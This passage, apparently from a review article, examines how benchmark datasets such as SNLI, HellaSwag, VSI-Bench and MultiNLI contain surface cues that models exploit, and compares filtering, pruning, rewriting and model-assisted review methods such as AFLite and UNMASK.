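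*Judging by the Cover* compared AFLite with a method that looks for six named surface cues on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each method left 476 pairs of answers. A classifier that used surface cues could still separate true from false answers with an AUC of 0.603 after AFLite and 0.528 after the other method. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks true answers above false ones, and 0.5 is chance level.

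Each method did best on the measure closest to what it removes. AFLite, which works on embeddings, did best on the embedding measure, and the named-cue method did best on surface cues. These results don't show which method would make scores more valid, but they suggest that a team should measure both embeddings and surface cues, since a dataset can be clean by one measure and not the other.

### Training on the test set

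Automatic filters rarely distinguish between what a model has learned from the dataset's own patterns and what it already knew. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do so for benchmarks of questions about images and videos. The usual check for these benchmarks is to hide the image or video and see how many questions a model can still answer.

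Their stress test divides the test set's questions into five parts, trains the language model Qwen2-7B on the text and answers of four parts, and scores it on the fifth. It repeats this until each part has been held out once, so every question has a score from a model that never trained on it. Subtracting the untrained model's score shows how much the model gained from training on the other questions. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gives the right option. For numerical questions, it measures how close the model's answer is to the right number. The differences in the table are calculated from unrounded scores.

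| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on the other parts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench fill templates with different objects, which creates strong patterns. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of 64 cases, while a bookcase is the right answer in none of 42.

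MMMU consists of exam-style questions from many subjects. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, but Qwen's average probability fell after training on the other questions. Brown and colleagues conclude that models answer such questions mostly from prior knowledge. However, Qwen's share of correct answers rose by 5.4 points, so whether training helped depends on the measure.

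MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions would have looked equally clean in an ordinary test with the picture hidden, because the untrained model scored close to chance on both (24.2 and 25.5). Subtracting those scores from the trained model's shows that training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

The team also built a version that is easier for a reviewer to interpret. It uses a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on features chosen by hand. For questions about an object's size, almost all of the classifier's predictive power came from the average size of that kind of object. Dishwashers, for instance, average 90 cm and hardly vary. A designer who knows this can drop the dishwashers or choose objects whose sizes vary more, much as KoBEST's linguists could act once they knew about the numbers.

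### Hand-written filters, automatic pruning and random removal

Brown and colleagues then compared three ways of removing questions from VSI-Bench. In iterative bias pruning, a program removes a batch of the questions that score highest in the stress test, reruns the test on the rest, and repeats this up to a set limit. For the second, people wrote a filter for each type of question, based on answer statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. The third was random removal.

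They judged the results with LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model they had trained on 10,000 questions from the same templates. The training raised its score by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it, so most of the apparent improvement did not depend on the video. The main outcome is the gap between the two scores, which should widen if pruning removes questions the model can answer from text alone.

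| Method | Questions removed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 |
| Random removal | 54% | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Automatic pruning within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |

The hand-written filters lowered the score without video from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with video from 57.1 to 48.7, which widened the gap between them from 12.4 to 16.7. Random removal barely changed the gap, so the improvement depended on which questions were removed. Automatic pruning widened the gap by roughly half as much as the hand-written filters did. When the program ranked all multiple-choice questions together and all numerical questions together, instead of working within each question type, it removed 19.5% of the questions and the gap stayed at 12.4.

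This is the closest available comparison between people's knowledge of cues and an automatic score, and people's knowledge did better. But it was a single pilot on one benchmark, and nobody read or rewrote individual questions. The hand-written filters widened the gap by more than 3 points for only two of seven models, the two that had scored highest without video. They also removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so the remaining questions test a different mix of skills. The team did not repeat the stress test on the remaining questions.

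On MMMU, where the stress test had found little to learn, removing the 100 highest-ranked questions raised another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points. As expected, this was within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 points produced by a thousand random removals of 100 questions. But the same model's gap had also hardly changed on the filtered VSI-Bench, so it might not have changed here even if the pruning had worked.

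The choice of screening model also had a large effect. The language model and the random forest selected 1,132 different questions for removal, and only 68 were on both lists, although the lists differed in length and ranking method. Replacing Qwen with another language model, LLaMA-3-8B, changed about 40% of the thousand highest-ranked questions.

These figures can't be used to predict how much pruning would help a text benchmark. A few answer statistics explain much of the problem in VSI-Bench, whereas SNLI has many small cues that would be harder to cover with hand-written filters. The stress test would be easy to apply to text benchmarks. A team could hide the premise in KB-COPA, train a model on four fifths of the alternatives and use it to score the rest, keeping near-duplicates in the same part. Subtracting the model's score before this training would be particularly useful for commonsense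 questions like those in CODAH, where a model may legitimately use what it already knows to reject an absurd ending without the context. Only the improvement from training points to cues.

The separation is imperfect because training also teaches a model how to answer. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often failed to name an option. Counting those answers as wrong, instead of giving them credit for a guess, would raise the difference from 13.1 to 18.4 points.

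### Lost items and doubtful labels

Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove items that are merely easy. One of their examples pairs the premise "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" with the hypothesis "A man smiles". This is a valid entailment, and a test of inference should probably include some items like it.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that collecting items on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. A filter can remove nearly all examples of a skill that the screening model already has. If that model handles negation well, for instance, the filtered test may contain so little negation that a later model could handle it badly and still lose few points.

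One reply is to publish the filtered items as an additional test and keep the full one, as Gururangan and colleagues did with their Hard sets and Brown and colleagues did with VSI-Bench. Another is that easy items contribute little once models get almost all of them right. Bowman and Dahl estimate that distinguishing accuracies of 98.0% and 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as distinguishing 80% and 81%. They would still rather pay for larger and better tests, though they calculate that 500,000 NLI items with ten labels each would cost more than a million dollars. They also recommend having experts add items to a crowdsourced dataset to correct its artefacts, which is closer to model-driven review.

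Wrong labels are a more serious problem. As the correction of CTKFacts suggested, a filter that removes predictable items will usually keep mislabelled ones. If it keeps a fifth of a dataset and all of the mislabelled items, their share becomes five times as large. For example, AFLite kept an SNLI item that pairs "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" with "A man giving a speech". The label is neutral, but many readers would choose entailment.

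Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They ran AFLite with 18 screening models on the validation sets of SNLI, MultiNLI and two commonsense benchmarks. Each item in the two NLI sets had labels from five annotators. The stronger the screening model, the less the annotators agreed about the items that remained. They agreed much more about the items AFLite removed in its first round, whichever model did the screening.

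Some sentences have two reasonable readings, so low agreement does not prove that a label is wrong. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such items and having models predict how people's answers divide. Accuracy against a single majority label is a poor measure of performance on these items.

A more common solution is to have people check what the filter selects, as the HellaSwag team did, although this brings back much of the labour that automatic filtering was supposed to save. *ARCH-B* (2026), an image-based benchmark about architecture, used four models to screen 2,200 generated questions. Human reviewers then checked the 1,013 questions that at most half of the models answered correctly, partly because a question that every model gets wrong may be ambiguous or invalid.

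### Models that resemble the screening model

Filtering can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 items correctly, and both get the same 100 items wrong. If a team keeps only the 200 items that the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0% and the second 50%, although their scores on the full test were equal. Bowman and Dahl point out that this rewards researchers for building models that make different errors rather than fewer errors.

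Phang and colleagues confirmed the effect in experiments where they trained the evaluated models separately from the models that did the screening. When both started from the same pretrained model, the evaluated model still nearly always fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and never rose. This makes the filter a more likely cause of BERT's low score on PIQA.

The rest of the ranking was unstable too. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest screening model. Phang and colleagues note that some reshuffling is expected when scores are this close, because a few items can change a model's rank. This helps explain the instability, but it doesn't make the filtered test any better at ranking models. On the two commonsense benchmarks, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended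 to rank higher.

Items that people write to fool a model show a similar bias. The second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI targeted RoBERTa models. On those rounds, RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance after training on SNLI and MultiNLI, while most other models scored at about chance.

Screening with several models should reduce the disadvantage for any one of them, but Phang and colleagues expect doubtful labels to remain a problem. They also advise against using the screening model to show how difficult a filtered dataset is. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, checks for bias by comparing the model families used in its filtering with three models that were not.

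Showing the screening models only part of each item can prevent some unnecessary removals, but a low threshold can still remove questions by chance. *ExAct* (2025), a benchmark of expert comments on videos, gives several language models the five possible answers without the video and removes a question if more than 20% of the models choose correctly. If five models guessed independently, at least two would be right about 26% of the time, so the rule would discard about a quarter of the questions even if none contained a cue. Training a model on the other questions and requiring repeated success, as AFLite does, would make these chance removals rarer.

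Model-driven review should disadvantage the ad-hoc model less than filtering does. A linguist who corrects a skewed phrase selects items because they contain the phrase, and so also changes items that the model got wrong. However, the ranking experiments all concern filtering or attacks on a model. A comparable test of rewritten items would need several ad-hoc models and a separate revision for each.

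## Tests with large language models

Most of the evidence on cues comes from models trained on a benchmark's own training set. People now generally put the test item in a prompt for a large language model instead, perhaps with a few solved examples, so the model has little opportunity to learn that an SNLI item containing "nobody" usually has the label "contradiction".

A prompted model can still do well on an incomplete item. It may use a cue from the solved examples or infer the answer by comparing the options. The item itself or the relevant fact may also have been in its training data. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, call shortcuts that come from examples in the prompt "acquired" and those the model already had "instinctive".

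### A cue that only trained models used

*Auditing Failure Attribution* directly compares trained and prompted models on a task outside language inference, which is to find the step where an AI agent's run went wrong. In 310 of 311 runs from one agent, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the faulty step, an unintended result of how the benchmark's makers inserted the errors. Always picking the last step with reasoning therefore gives the right answer for 99.7% of these runs.

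Two small models trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%, while three prompted models, including GPT-4.1, scored between 56% and 59%. The researchers then added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which moved the cue but not the error. The trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points, and the prompted models' scores fell by at most 9. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, lost 4.5 points before training and more than 30 afterwards, so training must have created most of its dependence on the cue.

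That cue is an oddity no model would predict beforehand. In language benchmarks, however, a model can recognise some cues, such as a wrong answer that makes no sense, without training.

### Choosing an answer without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the answer choices from multiple-choice items in HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC (a set of school science questions). Each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. The highest score was LLaMA-2's 58.5% on HellaSwag, where guessing would give 25%.

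To test whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers showed them each question with either four identical copies of the right answer or blank options. Only a model that had memorised the letter of the correct option could beat guessing, and the models almost never did. However, this test can't detect a model that recognises the text of the right answer, which is a real possibility for HellaSwag because its right endings come from existing video captions and WikiHow articles.

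Next, the models judged one option at a time as true or false. A model that accepted the right option and one wrong one got half a point, as if it had guessed between them. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, which suggests that they compare options. True-or-false answers also don't show which of two accepted options a model prefers, so this method may underestimate what a single option reveals. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with single endings, apparently because the wording of each ending was enough for them to judge it.

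Finally, Balepur and colleagues had the models guess the missing question and then answer it, which worked about as well as choosing an answer directly. In a sample of 50 ARC items that LLaMA-2 got right this way, 18 of its guessed questions meant the same as the originals. In a sample of 50 items that it got wrong, none did. Reconstructing the question takes knowledge and reasoning, unlike reacting to a word such as "not".

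The solved examples in these prompts could have taught the models some cues. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) left out the examples in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* and tested 12 newer models on ARC, MMLU and a set of graduate-level questions. All the models still scored well above chance without seeing the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason before answering raised accuracy significantly in 25 of 36 cases when they saw the question, but in only 15 of 36 when they didn't.

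The models' written reasoning offers some evidence of how they chose. In a sample of 180 ARC answers, the models sometimes relied on superficial features. One, for example, picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements (spiders don't eat grass) or guessed the question. Their guesses matched the original question 83% of the time when they chose the correct answer and 9% of the time when they chose a wrong one.

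A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, though here the reasoning passed three checks. In one of them, the models usually mentioned cues that the researchers had planted. The researchers also can't rule out that some models had seen ARC in training, which would make the answers much easier to guess.

Knowing that three of a science question's options are false is part of what the test should measure, much as in CODAH. Choices-only scores from prompted models therefore mix artefacts with legitimate knowledge. Brown and colleagues address this problem by subtracting an untrained model's score.

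One example from the 2025 study resembles a small model-driven review. The question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other items belong in a kitchen. The researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, and the model then wrongly chose the bottle.

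The item described as fixed still has an odd one out. The revision only made the odd option a wrong answer. If a team revised every item this way, avoiding the odd option would become a useful strategy, so that option should be right about as often as any other.

### What is wrong with HellaSwag's wrong endings

General knowledge is a weaker defence for HellaSwag, because the right ending is supposed to depend on the events just described. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) examined all 10,042 questions in its validation set, which most people use as the test set. They told Claude 3.5 Sonnet which ending was meant to be right and had it look for faults in each question.

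Claude found at least one nonsensical wrong ending in 84.5% of the questions and a nonsensical right ending in 1.5%. If nonsense occurs independently in each of a question's three wrong endings, the 84.5% figure implies that about 46% of wrong endings are nonsensical. A model that can recognise nonsense could therefore rule out many wrong endings without reading the context. Claude also judged that another ending was as good as the official one in 21.1% of the questions, and it disagreed with the official answer in 3.7%.

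A revised version of the paper, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead and found implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of questions. But when two people checked 100 questions for this fault, they agreed on only 40, fewer than expected by chance. Gemini agreed with one of them on 79 questions and with the other on 47. The percentage therefore depends heavily on what a reader counts as implausible. People and models also disagreed so much about which other endings were equally good that Chizhov and colleagues dropped this criterion from their later analysis.

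A more objective test is to hide the context, which the researchers did with ten models, without training or solved examples. They scored each ending by how predictable it was to the model, and also asked the two largest models to choose an ending directly. The table gives accuracy in per cent, calculated from the paper's rounded figures. The last column shows the share of above-chance accuracy that remains without the context.

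| Model | How it chose | With context | Without context | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | predictability | 62 | 47 | 59 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | predictability | 84 | 62 | 63 |
| OLMo 2 32B | predictability | 87 | 65 | 65 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | direct choice | 92 | 70 | 67 |
| OLMo 2 32B | direct choice | 86 | 50 | 41 |

These models kept between two fifths and two thirds of their above-chance accuracy, although none had been trained to answer from the endings alone. This is strong evidence that HellaSwag's endings give away many answers to prompted models too. Length is one of the cues, since Llama's accuracy was 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong ending was. Familiarity with the original captions and articles may also help the models.

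Chizhov and colleagues put more emphasis on a different result: on average, 68% of predictions stayed the same without the context. They conclude that the context plays no decisive role in those questions. This doesn't follow, because a model that reads the context perfectly will also give the same answer whenever its guess without the context was right. When Qwen 2.5 32B chose directly, 70% of its answers were unchanged, and nearly all of these (67% of all its answers) were correct. Unchanged wrong answers are better evidence that a model ignores the context, and they made up 26% of Llama's answers but only 3% of Qwen's.

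### GoldenSwag, the cleaned subset

The researchers also released GoldenSwag, a subset of 1,525 questions. They first removed questions with grammatical errors, doubtful answers or large differences in length between the endings, then those that at least seven of the ten models had solved without the context. On the remaining questions, the smaller models scored below chance without the context, while the larger models' scores with the context rose.

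The below-chance scores result partly from the selection, because the researchers tested models on a subset that those same models had helped choose. A score from a model that was not involved in the selection would be more convincing. None of the filters removes a question just because a wrong ending is nonsensical, although this was the most common fault.

The subset also covers much less than the original. Claude found grammatical errors in 95.7% of the contexts from video captions, so at most about 140 of the 3,243 caption questions can remain. GoldenSwag therefore tests almost entirely on how-to articles. Rewriting the faulty sentences would have kept the captions but taken much more work.

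### Rewriting items into variants

Another way to look for shallow success is to change an item and see whether the model still gets it right. *HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns 1,600 English and Chinese questions into seven variants each. One variant rephrases the context, another adds a negation, and others ask for the cause of an event or the correct order of sentences. The language model Qwen-Max wrote 24,260 variants, and people checked them and kept 11,200.

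People scored 96.0% on the original questions and 96.9% on the variants. Qwen-Max fell from 90.6% to 73.7%, and Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, from 71.4% to 51.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that all 41 models they tested are far from robust.

Reliance on cues or memorised wording doesn't explain the results for individual variants well. Rephrasing the context and the right ending, which should hurt a model that had memorised them, caused little difficulty. Negation was by far the hardest variant, with an average accuracy of 9%, well below chance. In the paper's example, a woman grips a barbell and the item continues "The lady will not". The right answer is the least plausible ending, "swings and lands in her arms", which, unlike two of the wrong endings, doesn't fit the sentence grammatically. A method that favours predictable text would tend to pick one of those two, whatever the model understands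 about weightlifting.

The variants also test different skills, so a model may know how people lift weights and still be bad at ordering sentences. To attribute a drop in performance to a cue, a researcher has to remove or reverse the cue and leave the rest of the task unchanged, as Kavumba and colleagues did when they changed COPA's premises.

Newer models do much better on simple tasks but still make occasional mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models got between 96% and 98% of prompts right on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often these five models would answer all four prompts in a family correctly on each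 of four tries, which takes 16 right answers. The average was 85.8%.

Some fall is unavoidable because even random errors add up. If a model had a 97% chance of being right on each independent try, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in certain prompts. Those prompts could contain misleading cues or just be difficult for the models. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which points more to trouble reading images than to habits of wording. The standard is also demanding for people, who got 90.8% of the original prompts right on their only try.

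Kelly and colleagues show that a single score hides unreliability. For a benchmark like KoBEST, close variants of a question would be more informative about cues if each kept a suspected cue but changed the correct answer.

### Language models as writers

Language models can leave strong cues in the benchmark items they write, as Proebsting and Poliak found for natural language inference. Their classifiers, which saw only the hypothesis, reached up to 96% accuracy, but had trained on thousands of similar items. The scores therefore don't show how well a prompted model could exploit the same cues without that training.

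A team that expects people only to prompt models might worry less about such cues. But once it publishes a training set, or enough test items to learn from, it can't stop people from training models on them.

In HellaSwag, only the wrong endings are machine-written, and a model may detect the difference in style without any training. Balepur and colleagues therefore recommend producing all the options in the same way.

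### UNMASK: a language model as reviewer

Language models can also take over part of the reviewer's work. In a review like KoBEST's, people look for phrases that are correlated with a label, but a correlation doesn't show whether any model relies on the phrase. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, added a test of this and tried it on MultiNLI:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 items in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that can check any item, for example for a negation in the hypothesis.
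2. A program counts how often each pattern occurs with each label. It keeps patterns whose skew is statistically significant, after correction for the number of tests, and appears again in items held back for checking.
3. The program looks at items that have the pattern but not the usual label, and checks whether a trained classifier wrongly predicts that label more often than when the pattern is absent.
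4. GPT-4o edits items to remove the pattern without changing the right label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.
5. The classifier labels both versions. If its probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average, and the fall is significant, the pattern counts as one that the classifier uses.

The edits test whether particular words cause a classifier's predictions. Suppose a classifier labels "He never eats meat" a contradiction of a premise about a man ordering steak every night. The label might depend on the word "never" or on the conflict between the sentences. If changing the hypothesis to "He is a strict vegetarian" sharply lowers the classifier's probability for contradiction, the original label probably depended partly on "never".

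GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, which the program reduced to ten. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. The table shows five of the ten. The third column gives the percentage of items with the pattern that have the associated label, compared with 33% of items in the balanced sample. The fourth gives the average change in the label's probability after the edits, apparently for BERT.

| Pattern | Label | Label's share | Change in points | Used by |
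|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | entailment | 39% | −15.0 | both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 60% | −11.1 | both |
| The hypothesis contains a negation | contradiction | 53% | −7.9 | both |
| "Is" or a similar word in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 72% | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 83% | −7.4 | neither |

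The strongest correlations did not produce the largest effects. Shared words (first row) affected BERT most, but reviewers who ranked patterns only by skew would start with the last row and might ignore shared words.

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as proof that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model uses a pattern. The evidence for this is weak, because although the average change was almost as large as for negation, it came from only 27 edited items, too few to detect an effect of that size reliably. "Not confirmed" is therefore a safer description than "not used". The differences between BERT and RoBERTa are more convincing, because both models were tested on the same edits and RoBERTa's responses to three of the patterns were close to zero.

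The edits can also change more than the pattern. GPT-4o may have to rewrite most of the hypothesis to leave two sentences with at most two words in common. A human reviewer who checked 50 of the edited inference items found that five no longer clearly had the right label, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". If a classifier rightly lowered its probability for contradiction by 70 points on a tenth of the items, the average would fall by 7 points even if it had ignored the cue, which is nearly the whole effect reported for negation. Equally large edits that leave the cue in place would be a useful control, much as *Auditing Failure Attribution* reworded a different step.

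In film reviews, words like "terrible" and "superb" were strongly correlated with the labels, but none of the 13 patterns tested passed the method's causal check. Presumably BERT could still infer the reviewer's opinion from the rest of the text when the word was removed. The check is useful to a benchmark team because correlations alone would have flagged these words for removal, even though they express the opinions the task asks the model to recognise.

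One run of UNMASK on MultiNLI cost less than ten dollars in language-model fees, so a team could afford to repeat it after every round of model-driven review. Reviewers would still be needed because UNMASK finds only patterns that fit in a line of code, and people have to decide whether a pattern is an artefact and how to rewrite the items.

A benchmark team should also be careful about judging a cue harmless because the model it chose for testing doesn't use it. Testing only RoBERTa would have left in three patterns that BERT exploits, and later users will bring models the team has never seen. Ravuru and Srivastava tested only trained classifiers on inference data, but the same pairs of original and edited items would work in a prompt. Giving them to current language models would show which of MultiNLI's cues still affect models without task-specific training on MultiNLI.
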